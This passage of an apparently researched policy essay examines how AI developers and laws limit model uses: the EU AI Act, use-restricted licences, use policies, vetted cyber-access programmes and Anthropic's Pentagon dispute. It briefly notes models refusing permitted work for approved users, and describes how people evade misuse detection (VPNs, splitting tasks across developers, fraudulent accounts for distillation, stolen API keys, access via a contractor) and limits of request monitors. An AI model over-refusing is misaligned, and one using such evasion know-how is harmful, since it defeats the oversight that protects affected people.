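A recruitment company then connects the model to its own software and instructs it to rank job applicants. The company has built a new system with a high-risk purpose, so it is the provider. From 2 December 2027 it will have to manage the risks of errors and discrimination, keep logs, write instructions for employers, design the tool so that a person can overrule it, and register it in an EU database. It may check its own compliance, because the Act requires no outside assessor for recruitment systems. Employers who use the tool must tell applicants. A national authority, not the AI Office, supervises the recruitment company and can order it to correct the tool or take it off the market. Such an order would end this use of the model but would not affect the chatbot or any other product built on the model.

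The Act does not require the recruitment company to show that ranking applicants is related to the purpose for which the developer trained the model, or that the people whose writing was used to train it would have agreed to this use.

Finally, a defence contractor uses the same model to pick out targets for an army from drone footage and intercepted messages. The Act doesn't regulate this use, because Article 2(3) excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a ministry or a private firm. The exclusion applies even if the system began as a civilian product and nobody has modified it. The developer still has duties for the general-purpose model it sells on the civilian market, but they don't cover targeting. If the contractor later offers its system to the police, the Act applies again, and some police uses are high-risk.

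The laws of war still apply to the army, and the developer's contract may ban military use. But the EU's legal demands, which increase when the model is used to judge job applicants, no longer apply when it helps an army decide whom to kill, even though the stakes are higher. This is because the EU's treaties leave national security as the responsibility of each member state. A purpose limitation for models enacted by the EU would probably have the same limit.

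### Forbidding the new purpose or regulating it

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's rule would bar the insurer from having the hospital's model, but the AI Act would allow it. Pricing life or health insurance for individuals is on the Act's high-risk list, so from December 2027 the insurer would have to put the system through the same kind of conformity assessment as the recruitment tool. It would also have to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before using the system. It could then run the model on its callers, subject to the GDPR and insurance law.

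If the hospital turned its research into a diagnostic product, the product would probably be high-risk too, as a medical device. The Act therefore puts the use the patients volunteered for in the same category as the use they would have refused, because it ranks uses by their potential harm and not by how far they depart from the original purpose. Providers of high-risk systems who train on personal data must record why the data was originally collected, but no provision requires the new purpose to match the original one.

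The Act's approach suits general-purpose models better because it works even if nobody named a purpose at the start, and it allows useful second uses. Its weakness is that it depends on the list of uses in Annex III. A private landlord who has a chatbot rank prospective tenants by the tone of their emails is probably outside that list, unless the tool assesses their creditworthiness. The scholars' rule would cover this use even if nobody had foreseen it, provided that the model had a stated purpose and somebody noticed the new use.

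For models like the hospital's, with one sensitive function and data from identifiable volunteers, a ban on unrelated uses seems workable and fair to those volunteers. The AI Act gives them very little recourse. They could complain to the authority that the insurer had skipped its risk assessment, but not that it was using their voices to price insurance.

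## Licences that forbid uses of downloadable models

The hospital in Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's example could have kept its depression model away from insurers without any new law, by selling it under a licence that forbids using it to price insurance. Since 2022, developers of open-weight models have tried this on a much larger scale, publishing the weights with a list of forbidden uses meant to bind everyone who downloads a copy. This reverses purpose limitation, because any use not on the list is allowed. A list of forbidden uses suits a general-purpose model, because its developer could never list all the permitted ones.

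### How a ban should follow a model

A use-restricted licence relies on copyright. Copying a protected work requires the owner's permission, and running a model copies its weights into a computer's memory. The developer gives permission on condition that the user avoids the listed uses and imposes the same restrictions on anyone who receives the model or something built from it. A user who breaks either condition loses the permission, so any further copying infringes copyright. The developer can then ask a court to stop the copying, even if the two have never dealt with each other.

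The best-known licences of this kind are the Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) dates the idea to 2018. Early models released under these licences included the language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion. Meta lists the forbidden uses of its Llama models in a separate policy, which the licence obliges users to follow. The standard open-source licences, MIT and Apache 2.0, do not restrict how a model is used.

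| | MIT and Apache 2.0 | Stable Diffusion's original RAIL licence | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | None | Harassment, medical advice, fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights, and others | Harassment, unlicensed professional practice, military use, and others |
| What a user must pass on | Licence text and notices | The use restrictions, as enforceable terms | A copy of the agreement |
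| After a breach | The permission may no longer apply | Developer may restrict use, "remotely or otherwise" | Meta may terminate, and the user must delete the model |

Stable Diffusion's licence also covers a second model trained to imitate the first from its outputs.

Many of the clauses overlap. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) compares several licences. BLOOM's forbids using the model "to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others", and Llama's policy forbids "harassment, abuse, threatening, or bullying".

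Standard clauses would have suited Kintsugi poorly, however. Stable Diffusion's licence prohibits use "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation", which could have ruled out the clinical support that Kintsugi built its model for. Llama's policy forbids inferring people's health without the "rights and consents required by applicable laws", so an employer with signed consent forms might be able to screen workers without breaching it. Kintsugi would have needed its own clause against screening workers and applicants. In a 2024 paper, McDuff and colleagues call for standard clauses to avoid confusing users, but accept custom ones in fields such as medicine.

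### The licences on the strongest models of 2026

Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October and calls it the most capable US open-weight model (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, agrees with that ranking but criticises the licence for combining nearly every restriction that developers of open models have tried. Users must accept a use policy, the only part of the licence that limits what they may do with the model. The other terms are about credit and money. Products built on the model must display "Built with Muse", and a company that deploys it and earns more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate licence. The terms also cover the model's outputs and any models derived from it.

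Lambert ranks Muse Spark Open behind two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Chinese developers have tended to restrict uses less. DeepSeek attached a list of forbidden uses to its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence in January 2025. Later that year, Zhipu released GLM-4.5 under the MIT licence, and Moonshot released Kimi K2 under a modified version that required only very large companies to display the model's name. In the United States, NVIDIA announced in May 2026 that future Nemotron models would also use a permissive licence, one the Linux Foundation wrote for AI models, according to OpenMDW (2026), the project behind the licence.

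If the newest Chinese models keep similar terms, someone whose intended use Meta forbids can use one of those instead. Chinese open-weight models are already widely used. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that they took seven of the top ten places by volume in August on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

### Does anyone own the weights?

These licences depend on a copyright that probably doesn't exist, according to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024). The article deals mainly with American law, under which a work needs a human author to be copyrighted. Engineers choose a model's training data and methods, but an automatic process sets its billions of numbers.

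The US Copyright Office took a similar view of AI-generated pictures in 2023. It compared a person who writes a prompt to a client who instructs an artist but is not the author of the painting. Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning applies to engineers who train a model. American copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and a model's weights are arguably just a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

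One objection is that courts do protect compiled software, which is also a long string of numbers that people can't read. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler translates code a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights in any form. The developer may well own the software that runs the weights, but users can run them with other software. The developer could also claim that the weights store its own copyrighted works, but it would then be making the same argument as the writers who are suing AI companies for copying their books.

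In March 2025, an American appeals court reaffirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that copyright requires a human author. The case concerned a picture whose owner had named his software as the sole author, so the judges didn't have to decide how much human involvement is enough. A developer could still argue that its engineers shaped the weights closely enough to count as their authors. Henderson and Lemley cite scholars who have similar doubts about copyright in weights under Canadian and EU law. The London and Munich rulings of November 2025 don't settle whether weights can be copyrighted, because they were about whether weights copy other people's works.

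### What a contract can still do

Without copyright, the developer has to rely on its contract with the person who accepted the terms. American courts require little more than reasonable notice to form such a contract, and anyone who downloads Llama from Meta's official page has to click to accept the licence.

But federal copyright law can override a contract claim under state law, which lawyers call preemption. Congress left some things free for everyone to copy, and a company shouldn't be able to use website terms to stop people copying them. Courts disagree about how broadly preemption applies. In 1996 a federal appeals court in Chicago enforced the terms packaged with a database on disc, reasoning that a contract, unlike copyright, binds only the parties to it. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York rejected a claim by the lyrics site Genius that Google had broken the site's terms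 by copying its transcriptions. In 2024 a judge in California went further and threw out X Corp.'s claims against a company for scraping public posts.

Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building competing models to be the hardest to enforce, since these come closest to recreating copyright. Narrow bans on harmful uses have a better chance. A clause against impersonating people, for example, protects those people and has little to do with copying. So the clauses that limit a model's purpose are among the most likely to be enforced, at least against the person who agreed to them.

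Suppose a recruitment company accepts Meta's terms, fine-tunes Llama to score job applicants, and publishes the result without any licence. An employer that hasn't agreed to any terms downloads the model and uses it in a way that Meta forbids. If Meta owned copyright in the weights, it could still sue the employer, because copyright applies even to people who haven't agreed to a licence. Without copyright, Meta would have to rely on its contract, which doesn't bind the employer, so it may be left with a claim against the recruitment company for failing to pass on the terms.

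Even against the recruitment company, Meta would have trouble showing a loss. Contract damages normally compensate the party that sues, but the people harmed here are the applicants, and Meta gave the model away. It could claim harm to its reputation but would struggle to put a figure on it. Copyright would have offered more, since American courts can award a fixed sum for infringement of a registered work without proof of loss. Meta could ask for an order to stop the use, but it would first have to find the employer and then show that the terms bind it.

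Developers have their own reasons not to sue over breaches of their licences. Many have trained models on web pages whose terms forbid scraping, so a ruling that enforces online terms strictly could be used against them. Henderson and Lemley suggest that this may also explain why Google has not sued the companies reported to be scraping YouTube.

### No known lawsuit over a forbidden use

In late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce a responsible-use term, even though people were using open image generators to make sexual images of others without their consent. None seems to have done so since. In October 2026, Lambert described a licence like Muse's as unproven in court and expected Meta to pursue only egregious violations.

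Two episodes come close to a developer enforcing a limit on how its model is used. In March 2023 Meta sent takedown notices over unofficial copies of the first Llama model, but gave up as the copies spread and some recipients contested the notices. Meta objected to the copying, not to a particular use. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to make harmful images with its hosted AI service. That case relied heavily on computer-hacking law, which does little to help a company that has invited the public to download its weights.

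Public authorities can act against harmful uses of a model without relying on its licence. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to make fake nude images of real people. The suit relied on California's law against unfair business practices. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures ban harmful uses than leave the choice to companies, because lawmakers answer to the public.

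California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 requires developers of large generative systems to include a licence condition that licensees keep the system's ability to label what it generates. Developers have a legal duty to enforce this condition by revoking the licence within 96 hours of learning of a breach. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this will achieve much for open-weight models.

### Why some firms comply anyway

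A licence term can change what a company does even if no court would enforce it. Henderson and Lemley accept this, particularly for corporate users. Such users may comply just to avoid a long and expensive lawsuit. Henderson and Lemley also cite research by the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, who found that people feel they should keep to a contract even where the law wouldn't make them.

Supplier audits give companies a further reason to comply with model licences. A bank buying recruitment software, or a company looking to acquire the seller, may ask the seller to list the models in the software and promise that it has the right to use them. A seller that is breaking Meta's licence would then have to disclose the breach, hide it, or switch models. This can happen without Meta winning a case or even knowing about the breach. But an audit that checks only whether a licence allows commercial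 use would miss a forbidden purpose.

Such pressure works best on large, visible firms that care about their reputation, and these were never the most likely to misuse a model. It also deters people whose work makes models safer. For example, the terms of Llama 3.2 forbid users from circumventing its safety measures, with no exception for researchers testing them in good faith.

Developers can see very little of how others use their downloadable models. McDuff and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that the tools for detecting licence violations are badly lacking. A scanner can show that a program loads a particular model, but usually not what the program's owner does with the outputs. They hope that fingerprints in a model or watermarks in its outputs will eventually help to trace the model. They also suggest that developers may start weakening a model's abilities in forbidden areas before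 release.

### How widely developers use these licences

McDuff and colleagues reported in a 2024 paper that about 40,000 software and model repositories had a responsible AI licence by the end of 2023. For their 2025 paper, they looked at 1.7 million models on Hugging Face and found that only about 650,000 declared any licence. Of those, 12.1%, or roughly 78,000 models, had a licence with use restrictions, including Llama's and the similar terms of Google's Gemma models, while 61.5% had an ordinary open-source licence.

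Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) counted more in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, which put 19% of licensed models in its category for machine-learning licences, using data collected up to April 2025. The gap is probably partly due to how each team sorted the licences. The earlier work had found a share of over 20% after 18 months of rapid growth, so the number of restricted models has probably risen since 2023, but their share may not have.

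McDuff and colleagues also ran a website where developers could assemble a licence from ready-made clauses. It produced 308 licences in 14 months. Clauses against deception, breaking the law and malware were among the most popular, while those against uses that risk death or injury were chosen least. The team thinks this is because people find it harder to imagine a text generator killing anyone.

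### How often the restrictions disappear

The duty to pass on a licence's terms is easier to check than the ban on certain uses, because public sites show the licence attached to each model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models on Hugging Face, traced how licences change when someone builds one model from another. Licences tended to change from restrictive ones, such as those of Llama and Gemma, towards permissive ones. A fine-tuned version of a restricted model may therefore reach its next user with a label that permits any use.

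Jewitt and colleagues searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for Python programs that named popular Hugging Face models, and analysed the code to confirm that it loaded them. They then compared each model's licence with the application's, using a table of compatible licences. The licences conflicted in 35.5% of the 362,424 links between models and applications. In 85% of the conflicts, an application with a permissive licence used a model with a machine-learning licence. Only 0.4% of the applications built on models with machine-learning licences carried a licence of the same type.

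The 35.5% figure depends heavily on the table. The European Commission's licence-checking tool found conflicts in only 3.2% of the same links, because its rules were written for ordinary software and miss the duty to pass on use restrictions. A mismatch also doesn't prove that anyone has escaped the terms. Many of these programs probably contain no weights and fetch the model from Hugging Face, where the person who runs them may have to accept the original licence. An application with the wrong label may also have a harmless use, such as summarising recipes.

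Even so, a ban probably won't survive several handovers, because developers often lose much simpler terms. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, examined models labelled with the permissive licences MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD, which require little more than keeping the licence text and copyright notice. Of 4,077 models, 95.8% lacked the full licence text. Where a model did include both the full text and a copyright notice, only 5.75% of the applications using it kept its notice, although 74.2% of the applications included a licence text and copyright notice for their own code.

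### Llama and the Chinese military

Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024) reported on 1 November that institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army had built on Llama. The Ghanaian Times, which carried the story, describes a paper from that June by six researchers from three institutions, two of them part of the army's Academy of Military Science. The team had adapted Llama 2 13B, a model with 13 billion weights, into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence.

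SiliconANGLE's *Chinese researchers used Llama 13B to build chatbot optimized for military use* (2024) pointed out that Meta's terms did not allow military use. Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its policy. It could have terminated the researchers' licence, which would have obliged them to delete the model. But it had no way to check whether they had done so, and little prospect of getting a Chinese court to force them. Meta also learned of the project late, from a paper the researchers published. It might never have learned of a project whose team kept the work secret.

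Three days after the Reuters story, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US government agencies working on defence and national security, and to their contractors. It argued that American security and economic leadership would benefit if American open models became the global standard. RSIS (2025), a school of international affairs in Singapore, cites the change as a case of a Western company appearing to set aside its ethical principles. The licence did not prevent the change, because a developer can lift its own ban for chosen users at any time, without asking the people whose writing trained the model.

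## Use policies for models run by their developer

If the Chinese military researchers had built ChatBIT on a model hosted by its developer, the developer could have cut off their access. Customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, and they agree by contract to follow the developer's use policy, which lists permitted and forbidden uses. The developer can watch for breaches and stop serving a customer without going to court or owning any copyright in the weights. But it first has to recognise a breach, and it can seldom tell from a request how the customer will use the answer.

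### From the written policy to a closed account

A written use policy prohibits certain uses and gives the developer contractual grounds to stop serving customers who violate it. The policy can't detect violations by itself, and it probably has the most effect on companies whose lawyers read it.

When a developer checks the identity of an ordinary account holder, it may learn little more than the customer's email address, the means of payment and the country the connection seems to come from. The customer can disguise that location with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes the connection through another country.

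Classifiers are programs that score requests and answers for signs of forbidden use, and they can block an answer before the customer sees it. They check far more traffic than people could read, but not what the customer does with an answer. They work best on material that is forbidden whatever the purpose. For example, Anthropic compares uploaded images with known images of child sexual abuse.

Human reviewers can look at an account's history, its links to other accounts, and outside information. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators get leads from detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. Users can also report abuse. But reviewers can read only what the developer has stored, and the developer has agreed to store none of some business customers' requests. Botcrawl reports that OpenAI may limit such customers' access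 to its more permissive cybersecurity models because it can see less of who is using them and why.

The developer can then refuse a request, warn the customer, or suspend or close the account. A customer who loses an account keeps every answer already received and may open another account or switch to an open-weight model.

### One code review, two purposes

Suppose someone pastes in the login code of an online shop and asks the model to find security flaws. The shop's engineer might send this request to repair the flaws, and a thief might send the same words to break in. The difference is whether the shop's owner has authorised the work, which the code doesn't show.

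*Trusted Access for Cyber* sets out OpenAI's rules for cybersecurity work. Under these rules, an activity that could serve attack or defence counts as abuse if the user has malicious intent, lacks authorisation or exceeds it. This definition is sensible, but no classifier could apply it to a single request.

Even a developer that knows who a user is may not be able to tell whether the use is legitimate. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who broke into companies and extorted them. The attacker also claimed to have collected bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws, of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of those companies.

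A long series of requests reveals more than a single request does. An account that examines the login pages of forty unrelated companies in a week probably doesn't belong to a shop's engineer. But attackers can divide the work among models from different developers, so that each developer sees only part of it. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), groups the company banned increasingly seemed to use several AI models. One Russian influence campaign had ChatGPT write prompts apparently meant for another model to turn into videos.

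### What the ban figures show

Anthropic banned about 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, received 35,000 appeals and reversed 1,000 bans. In the second half it banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. Bans doubled, which could reflect more misuse, better detection or more users. About 3% of appeals succeeded in each period, but the rate of mistaken bans could differ because about 95% of bans were never appealed.

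Developers also publish case studies. Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and weapons development. In one case, a Russian espionage group used Claude in operations against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, and says they aren't typical. In a separate study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity. It included only accounts it had enough detail about, so the sample leaves out the attackers who revealed least.

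Neither kind of report can show how much misuse a developer missed. In another of the September cases, criminals stole a company's API key, the code that identifies a paying customer's software to the model. They used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and their requests carried the legitimate customer's identity. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The safeguards on those models may have worked, or attackers may have escaped notice. Outside testers could estimate the miss rate by running mock attacks and fake campaigns, with the developer's agreement, and counting how many the developer caught.

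### The Russian and Iranian campaigns

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two influence campaigns whose accounts the company had banned, and rates their severity at 5 and 4 on a six-point scale. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, they were the first high-impact campaigns OpenAI had reported.

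The Russian campaign, rated 5, ran a supposed research institute in Latin America and mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Its local employees apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. They seem to have produced much of the institute's published research, Antoniuk reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in Russia, so the operators used VPNs. They mostly had it write progress reports for an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The Iranian campaign put the names of seven invented Western journalists on nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted*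 (2026).

Writing a report for one's boss is an ordinary use of a chatbot, but these reports were revealing because the operators described the campaign in them. OpenAI could compare the operators' boasts with what had happened. It found that stories planted in established news outlets seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). A group that used ChatGPT only to translate press releases would have revealed far less.

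The bans took away the operators' writing assistant, but OpenAI cannot close an institute or withdraw an article. In August 2026 it had banned accounts that promoted another supposed expert group, the International Burke Institute. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (2026) that the institute's website stayed online. Exposure may harm such campaigns more than a ban, since editors who read about them can refuse the next article.

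### Access for a stated purpose

Besides listing forbidden uses, developers require users to state a purpose before using their models' strongest cybersecurity abilities, and they grant access for that purpose. This is much closer to purpose limitation than anything in a standard licence or use policy.

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview with restricted access on 7 April 2026. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and it had already found thousands of serious ones. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company did not plan to release it generally. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own and open-source software. Anthropic later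 added about 150 organisations.

Since October 2026, Anthropic has offered newer Mythos models through three levels of access, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, building attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
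| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main evidence | Proof of identity, description of the work | Also proof of expertise, such as an accreditation or past test reports | Also authority to test such systems, and a review involving the US government |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |

By default, approval covers only work on the applicant's own code, products and infrastructure, plus independent bug-bounty research. A security firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate approval for each service. Anthropic requires most users to let it store their data to look for misuse. It can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. At every level it prohibits extortion, election interference, physical damage and any request with "stated malicious intent", although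 malicious users can avoid stating their intent.

OpenAI's programme is similar. In mid-2026, it offered approved users GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions for tasks such as code review, and a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for authorised penetration tests. Users may work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and may not resell access or build it into products for customers. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals must show government identification and, since September, sign in with a physical security key. A contract addendum lets OpenAI make most customers pay, without the usual limit on liability, for claims that result from use that breaches its terms.

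Anthropic has a separate programme for the life sciences. Liu explains in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that Mythos and Fable are identical except that Mythos has looser safeguards, for users Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic therefore limits purpose through the safeguards around the model. A user approved for cybersecurity is still subject to the biology safeguards.

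The limits on access are much coarser than the purposes applicants state. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), a message to one successful applicant, says the company adjusted the account's safeguards to allow "the cyber use cases you described". But Anthropic defines its levels of access by broad types of work. A tester with permission to attack one bank can ask for the same help against another, and unless the requests reveal the change of target, Anthropic has to rely on the tester's promise.

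### How vetted access has failed

Outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). They belonged to a private online forum, and one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026) reports that they guessed the model's location from leaked information about Anthropic's past practices. They reportedly used it regularly for two weeks, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published the story. Careful vetting of the approved partners did not prevent this, because the group got in through a contractor's environment.

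Vetting also turns away people it is meant to admit. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher complained that OpenAI's programme had rejected him even though his identity check succeeded. Anthropic had approved him at once. Anthropic warns that the model may refuse permitted work even for approved users. OpenAI says on its current application page, *Request Daybreak Access*, that it doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse.

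A government can also end access for reasons unrelated to a user's conduct. On 12 June 2026, the White House ordered a ban on foreign nationals using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone in response, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Anthropic restored access after the government relented.

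In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security researcher Graham Helton compares these user-vetting programmes with banks' checks on their customers. American law made banks liable for what criminals did with customer accounts, and wilful blindness was no defence. AI developers mostly vet users by choice, so they can decide how much checking is worth the cost.

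### Chinese-owned firms and copied answers

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving any company that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in countries where it doesn't offer its models, such as China. It had already blocked customers in China, but some Chinese companies were getting access through subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force these companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to help China's military or improve rival models. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the change would reduce its revenue by an amount in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

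This rule uses ownership as a stand-in for purpose. Ownership is easier to check than a promise about use, though companies can hide who owns them. The rule also blocks harmless uses. For example, a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore can't use Claude to answer customers' questions about deliveries, even though an American competitor can.

One of the uses Anthropic feared is distillation, which means training a second model on the first one's answers. Developers' terms generally forbid customers to build competing models this way, but a student and a rival can send the same request for a worked solution to a maths problem. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which is no more than a busy programmer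 might have. Anthropic could detect the pattern across accounts and close them, but it couldn't take back the answers. The only case in its September report that involved its strongest models was distillation.

### Surveillance recordings on Microsoft's servers

A cloud company that has promised not to look at its customers' data can miss a forbidden use for years. Microsoft's terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In May 2025, after press reports about the Israeli military's use of its Azure cloud and AI services in the Gaza war, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and found no breach of its terms.

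On 6 August the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review, which found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that the company had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. He thanked the newspaper because some of its sources had information that Microsoft could not see under its privacy commitments.

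The main obstacle was Microsoft's rule against reading its customers' files, which it followed even while investigating. It looked instead at its own accounts, contracts, emails and messages, which can show that a customer is storing an enormous amount of data but not whether the files contain intercepted calls. Microsoft also can't see what customers do on their own servers or in other companies' clouds.

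Employees closer to the unit may have known more than head office did. Daily Sabah's *Microsoft Israel chief to step down over military surveillance ties* reports that the investigation examined whether Microsoft Israel staff had fully informed the company's leaders. Microsoft's final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, promises a review of how the company oversees employees' security clearances in some countries. That suggests official secrecy may have been part of the problem, though Microsoft does not say so. The company also promised stricter checks before signing national-security contracts and gave employees a way to report concerns anonymously. The Decoder points out that nobody examined the contents of the data and that the report doesn't mention the staff departures from Microsoft Israel.

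Microsoft acted seven weeks after the article, which was fast for a case of this kind. But according to the *Guardian* report quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the unit had apparently moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the article, and intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft stopped its own part in the surveillance but probably didn't end it.

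An AI developer that agrees not to store a customer's requests would have much the same difficulty. If it stores and reads everything instead, it collects a large amount of personal data, which needs purpose limits of its own. As a compromise, Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations in its cybersecurity programme keep the data in cloud storage that they control.

### When the developer changes the rules

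A use policy restricts customers, but the developer that wrote it can usually change it. OpenAI's policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses by name until 10 January 2024, when the company published a shorter policy without those words. The news site *The Intercept* reported the deletion two days later. OpenAI kept a ban on using its services to harm people or develop weapons. It said the old wording made it unclear whether it could work on projects such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with the defence company Anduril on systems for stopping hostile drones. Its October 2025 policy forbids national-security and intelligence uses unless OpenAI has reviewed and approved them.

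Google made a similar change on 4 February 2025. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, it had promised not to pursue AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The revised principles dropped those promises and instead commit the company to human oversight and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika argued that democracies should lead AI development and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. In June 2024, Anthropic had introduced exceptions to its use policy for selected government agencies, allowing uses such as foreign intelligence analysis. It later had a dispute with the Pentagon over limits it refused to lift.

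When OpenAI withdrew its ban on military use, the change applied immediately to GPT-4, which it had trained and released while the ban was in force. OpenAI didn't have to show that the new uses were close to the old ones. A data controller has much less freedom, because it can put old data to a new purpose only if that purpose is compatible with the original one, the person concerned consents, or a law allows it. Regulators might have used American consumer law to punish OpenAI if it had secretly served armies while advertising a ban, much as they punished Twitter for misusing phone numbers, but that law didn't prevent OpenAI from withdrawing the ban.

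Developers need some freedom to revise their policies because they can't foresee every harmful use. Anthropic's rule on Chinese ownership, for example, was a revision that tightened its limits. But a developer could promise to notify customers before loosening a limit and explain why, or agree to keep existing models under the old limits. Without such a commitment, the people who asked for a limit have little say in whether it lasts. Google's employees helped bring about its promise on weapons but had no vote when the company dropped it.

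## Government customers and the Anthropic case

OpenAI and Google loosened their limits on military use voluntarily. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to force Anthropic to do the same. Anthropic refused to give up two of its bans, and the Department declared the company a risk to national security. Two federal courts have since reached opposite rulings on that decision. The lawsuits put contract terms, emails and sworn statements on the public record, so outsiders know more about Anthropic's purpose limits than about most others.

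### Two bans that Anthropic could not check

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security work that Anthropic supplies through partner companies. Its terms were looser than those for ordinary customers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by January 2026 the terms allowed users to analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and do some kinds of intelligence collection. They had always banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

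For two years the Department did not treat the bans as a danger. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

The judge, Rita Lin, found that the bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic hands a model over, and the Department and its cloud providers test it before anyone uses it. After that the weights don't change, and Anthropic can't alter the model, shut it down or read what users ask it. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. If an analyst had used Claude to compile files on thousands of American protesters, Anthropic would probably have found out only from a leak or a news report.

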